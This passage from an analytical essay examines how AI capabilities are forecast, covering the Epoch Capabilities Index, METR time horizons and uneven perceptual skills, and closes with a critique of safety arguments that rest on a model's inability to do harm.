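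The number of necessary looks is also hard to guess from a video's length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared results on tests of video understanding. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If each extra minute had added another chance of a fatal error, the longer videos would have been nearly impossible. METR suspects that a question about an hour-long film needs about as many steps as one about a short clip, so the number of necessary looks would barely grow with running time.

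### One number for many skills

Forecasts often start from a single measure of how capable models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks, is one of the best known. It places models and benchmarks on a common scale and predicts a model's score with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Such an index can be used to compare models over many years, because new tests can replace old ones once models reach the top scores on them. But each model has only one C, so two models with the same index value have the same expected score on every benchmark, even if one reads clocks well and the other can't.

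The index works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. A rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores how high they score, so these figures don't show that models are evenly skilled, though they are easy to misread that way. If four models score 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent on mathematics, and 12, 9, 6 and 3 percent on reading clocks, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, yet all four read clocks badly.

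Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in benchmark scores after removing their common factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first of these sums accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it works as a measure of general capability. Twelve benchmarks make up 80 percent of its weight, and most of them test science, mathematics, programming or reasoning. The twelve do not include VPCT, which tests simple visual physics, or VideoMME, which tests video understanding.

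Both appear in the second component, which separates models that are good at long tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
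| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Simple visual physics | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Video understanding | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 had the lowest, which explains the name "Claudiness". Computer use and answering questions about pictures fall on opposite sides of the component, although both seem to require good vision. A forecaster who predicted computer use from vision tests alone would have ranked these models badly. However, the component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

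Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one factor explains so much, and its analysis doesn't settle which is right. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives success on very different tasks, so a model that improves at mathematics will also improve at reading clocks. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and scores rise together because customers want all of them. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics. The companies' uneven progress on BabyVision also suggests a contingent world. In such a world, when a perceptual weakness disappears depends largely on when developers decide to train the skill, and a general index can't predict that.

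A profile gives a separate rating for each ability. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed rating models on ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory. They also add the ten ratings into a total, which hides uneven abilities if readers remember only that number.

Suppose model A gets 99 percent of reasoning steps and 91 percent of visual steps right, while model B gets 95 percent of both right. Both average 95 percent, which hides the difference between them. The table shows how often each model would complete each of three 25-step jobs, if errors are independent and any error makes the job fail.

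| Job | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 reasoning steps | 78% | 28% |
| 20 reasoning steps, 5 looks | 51% | 28% |
| 5 reasoning steps, 20 looks | 14% | 28% |

The average wrongly predicts a tie on all three jobs. It also misleads about progress. If model A's reasoning accuracy improves from 99 to 99.8 percent, its success on the last job rises only from 14 to 15 percent. If its visual accuracy improves from 91 to 97 percent instead, success rises to 52 percent. Averaging adds the scores, so strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, but the chance of completing a job that needs every step is the product of the success rates for each step.

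*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, compares the Epoch index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. Ten points at the bottom of the scale need not represent the same amount of ability as ten points at the top, so a straight line on a chart of the index is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

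### Time horizons

METR uses a scale that is easier to interpret. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

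Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β is how strongly success depends on task length. METR gives an average β of about 0.6 on its software tasks, so the odds of failure rise 1.8 times whenever the task length doubles. At that rate, a model reaches 80 percent success only on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 28 minutes. The same curve gives about 40 seconds for 99 percent success, but METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure such high reliability accurately.

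In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These tasks still come largely from software work. METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

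The new report also included work that a computer can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So competence is uneven within research work too, with judgement lagging behind other skills.

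The speed of progress in METR's trend is better established than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

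Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to show that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Difficulty for the models hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that has just mastered three-minute tasks may seem to improve suddenly for this reason alone.

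### Horizons for computer use

METR's 2025 comparison, which reused published scores from nine benchmarks, shows how much horizons can differ between kinds of work.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
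| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

A factor of 50 sounds enormous, but at a constant doubling time it amounts to a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂ 50 ≈ 4 months × 5.6 ≈ 23 months

This agrees with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. Someone who looked only at the level in 2025 would have concluded that agents could barely use a computer, even though at the rate they were improving they would be doing hour-long tasks within a few years.

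Poor perception partly explained the gap. The OSWorld paper, which tested agents that operate a computer from screenshots, had found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75 percent of failures. But METR noticed that agents were about as far behind on WebArena, where they receive the structure of a web page as text and don't have to locate buttons by sight. Better vision alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

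The estimates for computer use were also the least certain. METR had only a total score for OSWorld, so it had to assume the usual β of 0.6, and it based the human times on demonstrations. It had no other benchmark of that kind with such short horizons, and it said it couldn't tell whether such skills would catch up or stagnate.

If the time horizon for computer use kept doubling every four months after March 2025, it would have grown 32-fold by November 2026, from between one and two and a half minutes to between about half an hour and an hour and a half. OSWorld can't confirm this extrapolation because its tasks are too short. Epoch AI reports that people take a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks and complete about 73 percent of them, while the best agents at the time completed a little over 40 percent. These tasks can show that agents have caught up with people on two-minute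 tasks, but they provide very little evidence about hour-long tasks. Any forecast for long computer tasks therefore needs a test that includes them.

### From hard exams to broad automation

Forecasters who see a model pass a very hard exam may conclude that it will soon do the jobs of people who pass such exams. Those who do are making the same mistake as the overseer, who assumes that a model that passes hard tests must also have easy skills, and they are basing a timeline on it.

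*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives some evidence of how far benchmark scores can run ahead of economic effects. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, reached 94 percent by September 2026, more than three years before Todd had expected a score near that level. Yet Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and that they were right. A forecast that economic effects would keep pace with the mathematics scores would have been badly wrong. Weak skills can't fully explain this gap, because companies take time to adopt any technology.

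OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents did on tasks from the company's own researchers. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model. Success varied this much within one company, on work that often involved code, so even a time horizon measured on software doesn't show which software tasks a model can do.

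Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the time horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own work with horizons estimated from the Epoch index. At 80 percent success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also gives an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts OpenAI's horizon at about 12 minutes.

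The estimates behind these ratios convert a general index into task lengths, and the conversion may account for part of the gap. Real assignments also include some that nobody could complete as written. If one assignment in ten is impossible, an agent needs 89 percent success on the others to reach 80 percent overall, which shortens its horizon considerably. The choice of 80 percent also matters, because the required reliability strongly affects task length. A curve with METR's average β that passes through 80 percent at 12 minutes predicts only about 28 percent success at three hours, but OpenAI's agents achieved 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours. If the two figures describe similar work, success depends less on length for OpenAI's tasks than for METR's, and probably more on the kind of task.

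A weak skill can also limit the automation of a job out of proportion to the time that skill takes. Suppose an agent does 80 percent of the work instantly, but a person still has to do the 20 percent that requires careful looking. The job then goes at most five times as fast (1 / 0.2), and it still needs a person until the agent learns to do the remaining 20 percent. METR makes the general point that the timing of automation depends on progress in the last skills to be automated. This explains why impressive exam results can have little effect on a job for years before the effect arrives quickly.

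### From a present weakness to a permanent barrier

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model that fails at something a child can do will be unable to do related work for a long time. Anyone who made that prediction about clock reading in September 2025 would have been wrong within a year, because the best ClockBench score rose from under a fifth to two-thirds.

The clock scores also show why precise forecast dates are unreliable. A straight line through the first and last scores reaches the human level around March 2027. If the leading model's odds of reading a clock correctly instead keep growing as fast as they did in the six months to September 2026, it reaches that level around November 2027. Both forecasts use the same leaderboard, and both could be wrong if a developer decides to train on clocks or if the remaining dials are the hardest.

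In Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts, most people had expected too little.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
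| Unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in a 2024 survey: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The forecasts of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest behind, along with those of the general public. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, names two mistakes of method. One was expecting that progress might return to its slower rate from before 2024. The other was reading scores on the wrong scale, without appreciating that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. The same applies to the success rates on batches of 30 looks, where the rise from 2 to 16 percent took as much improvement in perception as the rise from 16 to 40 percent.

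Todd's examples concern mathematics, programming and revenue, so they don't establish that perceptual skills improve equally fast. The clock scores and BlindTest show quick improvement in two perceptual skills, but connecting tangled lines without tools might still be lagging. The review does show that informed people repeatedly gave too little weight to growth they could already see.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50 percent horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model measured at that point had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR's figure was 27 hours, close to the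 original prediction, though it came from a different set of tasks.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which described a rapid path to superintelligence. They first found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, then revised that figure to about 75 percent. The scenario was still much closer to the outcome than a forecast of stagnation would have been. This record supports neither the view that today's failures will last nor the assumption that every skill will improve on the most aggressive schedule.

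### Safety claims based on inability

Some people argue for releasing a system on the grounds that it lacks an ability needed to cause serious harm, so it can't cause that harm whatever its users want. This reasoning is sound as long as the ability is really missing and stays missing. When the ability is perceptual, we can't rely on either condition.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent could open thousands of fraudulent accounts. To open each account, the agent must read sign-up pages correctly 30 times, and it gets 90 percent of these readings right. It succeeds in about 4 percent of attempts, and the developer reports that it can't do the job. But if the agent can retry freely and its errors are independent, it needs only about 24 tries per account on average. A low success rate protects people only when failures limit or deter further attempts, for example because the website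 blocks the user after a few.

The 4 percent figure can also rise very quickly. It becomes 40 percent at 97 percent reliability and 86 percent at 99.5 percent reliability. A new version with modestly better vision might not seem to warrant another safety review, yet it could make a rare success routine.

The improvement can also come without a new version. Users can give a model access to Python, which greatly raised scores on BabyVision. If the weights are public, anyone can train the model on the missing skill. A web page may also be available as text, so the agent needs little vision to use it.

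Testing a model by itself can understate the danger of uneven competence, because most people have the skills the model lacks. If a dangerous project required rare expertise that the model didn't have, the user would have to find a cooperative expert, but any user who can see can read a dial or say which of two wires is on the left. By doing these visual tasks for a model that has the expertise, the user may be able to complete a project that neither could complete alone.

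A claim of inability can still be useful if it is narrow. A developer can test the agent with the best available tools, many attempts and a person answering simple visual questions, then state which version and tools the result covers. The result should leave a wide margin. In the example, halving the error rate twice raises single-look accuracy from 90 to 97.5 percent, at which nearly half of all attempts succeed. Arguments based on access stay valid longer, because an agent that has no way to submit a sign-up form still cannot open accounts when its vision improves.

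### What a forecaster should track

The most useful way to start a forecast is to list the skills the job requires, estimate how often it uses each one, and multiply that number by the skill's error rate. In the job with 5 reasoning steps and 20 looks, model A would make an average of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 reasoning errors and 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 perceptual errors. About 97 percent of the expected errors are perceptual, so news about the model's reasoning hardly matters for this job. After perception improves, another skill may become the main source of errors, so the forecaster has to repeat the calculation.

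The required reliability matters just as much as the skill. For a task of n looks, the largest error rate per look that still gives a success rate S is roughly

−ln S / n

The table applies this to the batch of 30 looks, assuming an error rate that starts at 3 percent and halves every six months.

| Success rate the job needs | Largest error rate per look | Time until a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
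| 50% | 2.3% | 2 months |
| 80% | 0.74% | 12 months |
| 99% | 0.034% | 39 months |

An impressive demonstration needs to work only once, so it can come years before a company can leave an AI agent unattended. Two forecasters who agree about the rate of progress may still give very different dates because one is thinking of the demonstration and the other of unattended work. The wait between the two would be shorter if the agent, or a person checking its work, corrected its mistakes.

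It helps to track scores with and without tools separately, because scores with tools show what an agent can do at work, while scores without them help explain why. It also helps to compare the leading model with the rest, since a skill that one company's model has acquired is probably within reach of its competitors, even if most models still fail. When models solve some tasks every time and fail others every time, the list of failed tasks is a better guide to the remaining obstacles than the average score.

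Forecasters need to measure horizons in the domain they are forecasting, with tasks long enough to leave room for improvement. For an agent that will operate a computer all day, one-hour computer tasks repeated on every new model would be better evidence than a 27-hour horizon on software. Until such measurements exist, forecasting a wide range of dates is more honest than naming a single year.
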